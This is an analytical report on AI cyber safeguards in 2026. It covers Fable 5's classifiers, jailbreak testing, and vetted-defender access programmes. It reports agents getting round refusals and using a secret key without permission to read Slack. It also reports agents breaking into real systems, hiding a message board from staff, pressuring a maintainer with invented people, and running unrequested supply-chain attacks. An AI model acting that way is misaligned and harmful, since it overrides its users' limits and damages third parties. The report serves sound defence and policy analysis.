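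If a developer's request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API is flagged, by default it fails and returns a reason. Developers can choose to have another model answer flagged requests instead.

Opus 4.8 also has cyber safeguards, so it may refuse to build the Cardbox exploit too, and if it tries, it is much less likely to succeed than Fable 5. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives an attacker no uplift over Opus 4.8, but this is true only as long as the classifier catches the request. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with the safeguards on, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The work Fable 5 did in those turns may have been mostly preparation, since Anthropic says its classifiers kept the model from making any progress on its cyber evaluations.

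Fallback makes a mistaken flag less harmful because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. Attackers can learn from the notice that the system has caught them, but if the vendor hides the restriction, users can't tell whether a poor answer is the model's best. Fable 5 launched with a covert limit on its use for AI research, and Goldman (2026) reports that Anthropic reversed the policy a day later.

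The fallback model for blocked cyber requests also has to stay weak at developing exploits. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to it, but announced no such change for cyber requests. Opus 5 would be a poor fallback for them because it is much better at developing exploits than Opus 4.8.

### Monitoring and account bans

An attacker can spread a project over many requests that look harmless individually. To detect this, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It also uses the records to find legitimate requests that the classifier flagged by mistake. It logs staff access to the data and says it deletes almost all of it after 30 days. The policy rules out the model for companies that can't let a vendor store their source code for that long.

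Anthropic doesn't require this for Opus 5. That is hard to square with the ExploitBench results, where Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5.

Closing an account stops further use, but the user keeps any exploit they already have and may be able to open another account. Bans are therefore more useful against a campaign that lasts for months than against someone who needs one exploit the day after a patch is released. Monitoring may help most by showing the vendor what its classifiers missed.

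### What Fable 5 and Opus 5 allow

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories. Benign work includes secure coding, fixing known flaws and responding to incidents. Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, helps defenders more than attackers. High-risk dual use covers exploit development and penetration testing, which are routine for security professionals but could cause serious harm. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders.

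Anthropic accepts that exploit development has legitimate uses. It blocks this work on Fable 5 because legitimate and harmful requests differ in who is asking and what permission they have. It expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are acting in good faith.

| Task | Fable 5 at launch | Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure coding and fixing known flaws | Allowed, but sometimes flagged by mistake | Allowed, with fewer mistaken flags |
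| Searching source code for flaws | Often blocked, especially for flaws other models can't find | Allowed |
| Searching compiled programs for flaws | Blocked | Blocked |
| Penetration testing | Blocked | Blocked |
| Exploit development | Blocked | Blocked |
| Writing malware | Blocked | Blocked |

The rule uses the kind of file as a rough guide to who is asking. Cardbox's maker has the source code, which is the text that programmers write, and can fix any flaws a search finds. Someone who has only the compiled program, the machine instructions that customers receive, usually can't fix them, and Anthropic says searching compiled programs is more commonly an offensive technique.

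Access to source code is an imperfect guide to a user's intent. Anyone can download the source code of Firefox or the Linux kernel, so attackers can search it for vulnerabilities too. And a library that wants to check Cardbox before installing it may have only the compiled version. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi notes that the rule favours companies that release only compiled programs. Anthropic accepts that the rule will block some innocent searches.

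Blocking exploit development while allowing searches for flaws makes sense because developers can usually fix a flaw without a working exploit, while attackers need one. But the restriction does little to stop attackers who can build the exploit themselves once Opus 5 has found the flaw.

### Why most flagged requests can be legitimate

Attackers are probably a small minority of a popular model's users, so even an accurate classifier can stop far more legitimate work than malicious work. In an invented example, people send a model one million requests, of which 0.1 per cent are malicious. The classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

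- Malicious requests: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990 stopped, 10 missed
- Legitimate requests: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 stopped

Only 9 per cent of the flagged requests are malicious. Suppose the vendor makes the classifier stricter, so that it catches 99.9 per cent of malicious requests but wrongly flags 2 per cent of legitimate ones. It would stop nine more malicious requests and 9,990 more legitimate ones, or 1,110 legitimate requests for each extra malicious one. That could be worthwhile if a missed request might lead to an attack costing millions of dollars, but not if it would only give the attacker something a free scanner could find.

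Anthropic allows only requests that look clearly safe, and it calls this extra strictness a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

False positives affect some users more than others. Suppose security professionals sent 20,000 of the legitimate requests in the original example and received 8,000 of the 9,990 mistaken flags. They would lose 40 per cent of their requests, while everyone else would lose about 0.2 per cent. Longer sessions are also more likely to include a mistaken flag. If each request had an independent 1 per cent chance of one, a session of 50 requests would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

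Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. A drop that large doesn't have to let more attackers through. In the example, it would leave 1,647 flags, which could still include all 990 malicious requests caught before if mistaken flags fell from 9,990 to 657. But part of Anthropic's reduction comes from allowing source-code searches, so not all of it is due to better accuracy.

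Anthropic reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's and flag defensive coding much less often. It measured this partly on real traffic, using a language model to judge which requests were harmful or defensive. In the tests that covered searching for software flaws, Anthropic took the traffic from its own monitoring probes, so the sample would have left out any requests the probes missed.

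### How well the safeguards withstand attack

A classifier that catches almost every open request for an exploit may still fail against someone trying to get past it. Security researchers call a successful attempt a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks work for only one blocked task, while a universal jailbreak works for most or all of them. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though it doesn't expect them to be unbreakable.

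| Tester | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | Fable 5 completed 5% of tasks, Opus 4.8 57% and Opus 4.7 73% |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
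| Unnamed partner | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Harmful answers to single requests and some steps of longer tasks |

The first result is a fair test of the safeguards, because Anthropic chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually do. Fable 5 is more capable than either, so its 5 per cent reflects refusals and blocks, not a lack of skill. The bug bounties are weaker evidence because participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface, and those in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards. Trajectory Labs also worked on Opus 4.8.

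AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the final launch version. Published jailbreaks failed, but specialists devised a new one within hours, which qualifies the unnamed partner's result of zero. AISI didn't reliably get the model to complete a long task in that time. It described the findings as interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took.

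Exploit development usually takes many steps, which gives a classifier many chances to detect it. If the classifier had an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each step, it would interrupt 94 per cent of 27-step attempts. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a disguise that gets one step past the classifier may well get others past it too.

A jailbreak also matters less if it unlocks something attackers can easily get elsewhere. In June 2026, Amazon researchers used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which had built no primitives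 in ExploitBench's main set-up. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, though Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that accounts for what other tools can already do. Its example is a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would have rated this jailbreak severe at the time, on the assumption that no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

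Outside testers later attacked Opus 5's narrower safeguards. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, and that 10a Labs and the security company Gray Swan completed none. Flagging legitimate work less often does not appear to have weakened the safeguards much.

### Researchers' complaints about Fable 5

Security researchers began complaining soon after Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said asking for secure code was enough to get "downgraded" to Opus 4.8. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the same thing happened with his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work. The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use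 It* (2026) lists code reviews and reading a blog among the blocked tasks.

10a Labs found that the classifiers responded to the overall pattern of a task as well as to risky words, so Suiche's impression that the block was "keyword based" was probably wrong. But with such a wide safety margin, a user might not notice the difference. Anthropic lists secure coding and incident response as benign work, so these blocks were mistakes by the company's own standards.

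Anthropic had warned at launch that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, because it had chosen broad safeguards over more precise ones to release the model sooner. It said they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so it doesn't contradict the researchers.

Anthropic also reports that Fable 5, when used without a system prompt, refused 0.01 per cent of benign test prompts. This figure is little help in judging complaints about security work, because it covers 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy and presumably does not treat a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it.

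After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more routine coding and debugging, which made things worse for the researchers. Opus 5 eased the problem in July. thezvi reports that the share of tasks that triggered the classifiers on a coding benchmark fell from 42 per cent with Fable 5 to 5 per cent with Opus 5. He asked why Anthropic couldn't apply the same improvement to Fable.

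Anthropic partly loosened its cyber safeguards in September. It says that Fable 5.1's safeguards allow source-code searches and produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it is better at cyber tasks. This is reasonable, since each harmful request that the safeguards miss could do more damage with a more capable model.

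### OpenAI's public models

OpenAI's models seem to interrupt ordinary coding less than Fable 5 did. Thezvi says GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers never triggered on the benchmark where Fable 5's triggered on 42 per cent of tasks. Sol also refuses nearly all advanced cyber requests, so OpenAI appears to have blocked exploit work with fewer mistakes. But a coding benchmark may contain little security work, so Sol could still be refusing defenders' requests.

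GPT-6 Astra is at least as strict about exploits, since it refused every task in RemoteExploitBench. That test doesn't show how much legitimate security work Astra refuses, or whether it would keep refusing under the kind of attack AISI tried on Fable 5.

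## Giving vetted defenders fuller access

The safeguards that stop attackers also stop legitimate penetration testers. Between February and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set up programmes for these users. The vendor checks who they are and what work they do, then lifts some safeguards for their accounts or gives them a model that refuses fewer requests.

### How a firm gets approved

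Suppose the town library hires a small security firm to find out whether a stranger could take over its computers through Cardbox. The firm must build an exploit, but the public Claude models block that work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes what the firm must do to get the block lifted.

An administrator applies once for the whole firm, describes its work and chooses one of three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, so the firm needs this tier. Specialized Access is for teams with permission to attack systems such as power grids and flight software.

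Anthropic then checks identities. The applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. The firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

The firm also has to prove that it does this work professionally. A testing accreditation can be enough, as can a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. None of this proves that the library agreed to the test. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic appears to accept this confirmation without checking it.

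For account security, the firm must also attest that it uses logins a fake website can't capture, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says high demand is slowing reviews. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets it in the meantime.

Red Team Access alone doesn't allow the firm to work for the library. It covers the firm's own code, products and infrastructure, and each service the firm offers to clients needs a separate approval. Once the service is approved, the library may receive a finished report, but it may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The firm can give access to at most 75 people, all on the team named in its application. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

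Anthropic stores the firm's data while the firm works so that it can check for misuse, and by default people review whatever the automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from data storage, which presumably makes any misuse harder to spot. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees a violation of its policies. It can also remove a firm for serving clients without approval.

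### The programmes compared

OpenAI was the first to start, announcing a pilot in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, with more permissive models by invitation only. The rules at that point still prohibited malware creation and unauthorized testing of systems. In April, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participants, mostly large banks and technology companies. By June, OpenAI listed exploit development among the approved uses of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and in August it replaced these access levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

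Anthropic ran Project Glasswing alongside the original Cyber Verification Program for six months. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* described the verification program as a free scheme for Opus and Sonnet. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the company merged the two programs on 6 October.

Google started its Fairwind programme in September. It has more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the terms, and Shao reports that Google has since added its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, to the programme without cyber guardrails.

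| Programme | Who qualifies | Models | Safeguards lifted | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Glasswing, April to October | About 50 chosen organisations, then about 200 | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 | Some blocks on cyber work | Anthropic's security requirements |
| Original Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals | Opus and Sonnet | Some blocks on dual-use work | Data storage |
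| Defense Access, from October | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Blocks on defensive work, such as malware analysis | Identity check, secure login, data storage |
| Red Team Access, from October | Organisations | Same as Defense Access | Also blocks on penetration testing and exploit development | Proof of work, background checks, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access, from October | Organisations that may test critical systems | Same as Defense Access | Nearly all cyber blocks | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
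| Trusted Access for Cyber, February | Security researchers and teams | GPT-5.3-Codex | Some blocks on defensive work | Identity and trust checks |
| Daybreak Blue, from August | Adults and organisations | GPT-5.6 Sol, later also GPT-6 Sol and Luna | OpenAI's outer filters | Internal use; hardware security keys for individuals |
| Daybreak Red, from August | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, later also GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber by separate approval | Outer filters and most of the model's own refusals | Internal use, or a separate partner agreement |
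| Fairwind, from September | Governments, critical infrastructure and major technology platforms | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, later Gemini 4 Argon | Blocks on authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis | Background check, security staff only, records of use |

In April, only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. Since October, independent researchers with a paid plan have been able to apply for the newer Mythos 5.1, though only for defensive work. OpenAI, by contrast, has tightened access to Daybreak Red, which it offered to approved individuals in August and now restricts to organisations.

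### What an access level changes

OpenAI's test of advanced cyber requests shows how much each access level changes.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the filters around Sol, but Sol is still trained to refuse, so it completes only five more of every 1,000 requests. The filters may still be good at spotting these requests, but the test can't measure this because Sol refuses nearly all of them anyway.

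OpenAI had to train a model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to do this work. The company says it was responding to researchers who had run into persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

These figures probably understate how useful Daybreak Blue is, because most of its intended work, such as analysing malware or checking a patch, is less extreme than the requests in the test. Sol may do that work once the filters no longer block it. OpenAI's announcement gives no completion rate for such work, so the benefit to an ordinary defender is unknown. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that, before the launch, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

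Anthropic's tiers depend much more on the outer layer of classifiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Opus 5.5 made 50 attempts at the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench under each set of safeguards. For users with no special access, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none and 34 succeeded. The model was the same throughout, so the classifiers account for nearly all of the difference.

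The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted requests that the model completed and Anthropic counted attacks that worked. Anthropic's result raises a concern about Defense Access, which is meant for defensive work and has the lightest checks. If each attempt had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, someone who made five attempts would have about a 34 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.92⁵). In practice the chance depends heavily on the target, and the 46 blocks would give Anthropic plenty of warning.

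### The terms for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a few Daybreak Red customers on 5 November 2026. According to International Business Times, Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first users. OpenAI said it would extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, but its current terms still require separate approval for this model.

An approved organisation can't use the model until OpenAI has verified its security set-up. API requests must come from approved network addresses, so a stolen access key wouldn't work from elsewhere. Daybreak is off by default, so the organisation also has to turn it on for the project or request. The organisation may not resell access or build the model into a product for customers.

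OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, and limits requests that could seriously harm essential services. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* adds that the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work. These measures matter because the model itself refuses few requests.

### What defenders found, and who confirmed it

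Some of the best evidence that these programmes help comes from Firefox. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The figure comes from the vendor, but it counts flaws Mozilla's developers thought worth fixing. It doesn't measure how many an attacker could have exploited. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the increase may not be due entirely to the model.

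Mozilla's rating of the 81 flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber also provides outside confirmation, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that Mozilla has started releasing fixes.

In one of the two V8 flaws that GPT-5.6-Cyber found, the compiler wrongly skipped a safety check. OpenAI says Google fixed this flaw and listed it as CVE-2026-15903, a number outsiders can look up. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number for the second flaw. Anthropic says Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. The exploit could have let an attacker run a convincing fake banking site. That flaw now has a patch and a CVE number.

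OpenAI's results on the Linux kernel are much harder to confirm. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the owners of the affected software had patched everything OpenAI found, but TechCrunch reported only that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues. A proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it. Mozilla had only begun to ship its fixes, so the claim that everything was patched was probably premature. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw.

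Other claims can't be checked yet. In August, OpenAI reported three critical flaws in "a popular database" and more than 400 in an operating system kernel, but named neither product. Naming an unpatched product would help attackers, but withholding the names means the public has to trust OpenAI until the fixes are out.

The largest total comes from Glasswing, whose partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says the data came from only 33 organisations, an average of about 3,900 each. Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher. It would be roughly that high if all 200 or so partners found as many flaws on average as those 33, but the partners that answered the survey may be the ones with the most to report.

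### More reports than maintainers can handle

Fixes have come much more slowly than findings. Punto Informatico reported just over 9,300 patches for about 135,000 vulnerabilities by October, or about seven for every 100. The share of flaws fixed could be higher, because a single patch can fix several flaws and companies may repair internal systems without announcing it.

Anthropic's May figures for open-source software show that checking and patching lag behind discovery. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 severe flaws, and 75 of these had patches.

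Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of so many findings and so few fixes, and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic's explanation is plausible. Many of the reports were recent, and a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time and were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports from other people.

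A backlog is dangerous because researchers, by convention, publish a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Suppose Cardbox's maker can fix two serious flaws a week and receives ten. The flaws reported in the third week would be fixed by week 15, just in time. Those reported in the fourth week would not all be fixed until week 20, about three weeks past the 90-day deadline. If the researchers kept to the convention, attackers would then have the details of unpatched flaws.

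Companies that scan their own code avoid some of this delay. Anthropic says customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, because they could fix the code themselves instead of waiting for volunteers. So many defenders would benefit more from extra people to review and repair code than from access to a model that is better at building exploits. OpenAI sends a proposed patch with each critical finding, which should also help, although someone still has to check that the patch is correct.

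### Defenders who are left out

Glasswing began with the largest organisations. The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the first 50 or so partners as mostly US companies. The June expansion added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Losing the main power company in a country of five million would affect far fewer people but would still be a national emergency.

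Foreign defenders face further obstacles. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government takes part in every review for Specialized Access, even when the applicant is a European team that tests its own country's power grid. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received early access in June.

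Small teams may do the same work as large ones but find it harder to prove. An independent researcher can't apply for the exploit-building tier at Anthropic or OpenAI, however good their record. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The open-weight models tested in spring 2026 were poor at building full exploits, so the disadvantage was probably small for hard targets, but it will grow if those models catch up.

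Vendors have tried to reach these groups indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 in the background and gives customers a list of flaws and suggested patches, but doesn't let them ask for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which approved security companies use the models on their customers' behalf. Either arrangement would suit the library, which only wants Cardbox fixed, but not a researcher whose job is to build exploits.

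Money is another barrier. To help, OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, and Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits pay for using the model, but a volunteer maintainer with a backlog may have a greater need to be paid for their time.

### Stolen accounts and approved attackers

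An approved account is worth stealing because it comes with permissions the thief could not get by applying. Many of the programmes' conditions are meant to make theft harder. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since 1 September. Anthropic made API keys for Defense Access expire within seven days and set 15 December as the last day it would allow them.

Making keys expire after seven days protects more against a long campaign than against a single exploit. A key stolen at a random moment would work for another three and a half days on average. ExploitGym's main experiment limited each attempt to two hours, so a thief would have time for 42 such attempts in a row, and could run many more in parallel. Restricting keys to approved network addresses is a stronger defence, unless the thief already controls a computer inside the organisation.

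Shared access is harder to prevent, because the person sharing it has a valid login. Limits on the number of users help, but Defense Access has no default limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user. A careless company could give its sales department the same access as its security staff.

Vetting also rejects some defenders and approves some attackers. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the checks approve 90 per cent of the genuine applicants and 5 per cent of the attackers. The vendor would turn away 990 defenders and approve five attackers, each of whom would have a model that builds exploits on request. An honest applicant can also change jobs after approval, or use the model on a system they have no permission to test.

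The vendors' programme rules don't include the number of approvals withdrawn or the number of approved users who misused their access. Publishing those numbers would show how often vetting fails without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

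## Setting limits for agents

Vetting checks the person who uses a model, but an agent can do harm that its user never asked for. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* describes a minor case in Australia, where someone asked an AI assistant to get them into a fully booked gym class and the assistant exploited a weakness in the gym's booking system. The user apparently wanted only a place in the class, so vetting them would have found nothing wrong.

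### Why an agent is riskier than a chat

In a chat, a person has to deliver the exploit to its target. If a chatbot wrote a file that could take over Cardbox, someone would still have to email it to a library, see whether it worked and report any error back. An agent can do all of this itself, perhaps hundreds of times overnight, without needing a person's approval for any attempt.

Agents often hold credentials too, such as logins for a company's source code, chat system and servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated coding task in which a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without the user's permission, Astra took a secret key from the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

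An agent also reads text written by strangers, such as web pages and code, which may contain instructions meant for the agent. This is called prompt injection. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of such attacks, up from 96.23 per cent. If each attack had an independent 0.21 per cent chance of working, someone who tried 100 would have about a 19 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰). The security company Gray Swan used attacks selected from its own competitions and gave the attacker up to 15 attempts per scenario. It estimated a success rate of 8.5 per cent against Astra and 27 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

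The last difference is how agents respond to barriers. A person who sees "access denied" usually asks someone for access, but an agent may look for another way to finish the job. OpenAI tested this with mostly low-stakes office tasks in which the agent had just run into a warning or a refusal. Sol tried to get round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. Skill at building exploits makes this behaviour more dangerous because it gives the agent more ways to get round barriers.

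### Malicious users, hijacked agents and agents that overstep

An agent can cause harm because a malicious user gives it a harmful task, because it is hijacked, or because it oversteps. A hijacked agent has an honest user but follows instructions that someone else planted in material it reads. An agent that oversteps is working on its user's legitimate task, but by means the user didn't allow. OpenAI planned its safeguards for Astra around malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. Hijacking needs its own plan, because a model can be very good at staying within its user's wishes and still mistake an attacker's instructions for the user's.

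Vetting and classifiers work mainly against malicious users. An honest security firm passes every check, but its agent can still overstep. Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps against hijacking but not against malicious users. Limiting which machines an agent can reach and which passwords it holds reduces the damage in all three cases, so these limits are the best place for a deployer to start.

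### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could build exploits. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse cyber tasks and left its deployment safeguards off to see what the models could do. Shivam reports in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* that the models found vulnerabilities, gained internet access and reached Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ExploitGym solutions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI took days to discover this. Its agents had also set up a message board inside the company's network and worked together through it without staff knowing.

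Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic now counts four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan, and found no other case as serious.

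OpenAI (2026) described a similar error in a test run by Irregular. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, and also found and used credentials for it.

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These rates are less certain than they look because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

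In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July through general network monitoring and stopped the runs within an hour.

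Another case came to light in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

### From test conditions to ordinary use

Willison found the AISI result "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no classifiers. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions also pushed the agent towards breaking the rules, because it made the exercise seem impossible to solve within its scope. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and some they were not, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

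These conditions explain much of this behavior, but not all of it. Some agents overstepped even when they had all the information they needed to solve the exercise properly, and nobody had told any of them to deceive a maintainer.

The incidents are weak evidence of danger for someone who uses a public model with its safeguards on. AISI says that the configurations it tested aren't on sale and that it sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But a classifier that looks for exploit development may have nothing to detect when an agent uses a password it has found, as Astra did in the Slack example.

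The incidents matter more for vetted customers, whose working conditions are close to the testers'. A security firm with Red Team Access or Daybreak Red runs an agent with most of its cyber safeguards removed against a difficult target, possibly with an internet connection. The firm probably also has fewer people watching the agent than AISI or OpenAI did.

Cutting the internet connection would have stopped the agents in the AISI, Anthropic and Irregular tests, since none of them had to break out. The agents at OpenAI did break out, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software on the company's own network.

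### Astra's conflicting results

OpenAI concluded from its own tests that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. AISI tested an early version of Astra in a simulation modelled on recent incidents and found the opposite.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get round a reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during very hard ExploitGym tasks | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
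| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, with rules on when to ask | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious misconduct flag in simulated coding work | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people will install. The older GPT-5.5 never completed one in AISI's test, which ran with the cyber classifiers off. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real project was at risk.

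Part of the gap between Astra and Sol may reflect skill, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and Astra is better at hacking. The gap still matters to deployers, who have to worry about what an agent achieves as well as what it tries.

The temptation also differs between the tests. OpenAI built the ExploitGym test after the Hugging Face breach and put the forbidden shortcut on a server next to the task. In AISI's test, the way out was through strangers on the internet. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on the ExploitGym situation specifically, though it did penalise cheating in general. Astra may have learned to leave nearby servers alone without learning the broader rule that other people's systems are off limits.

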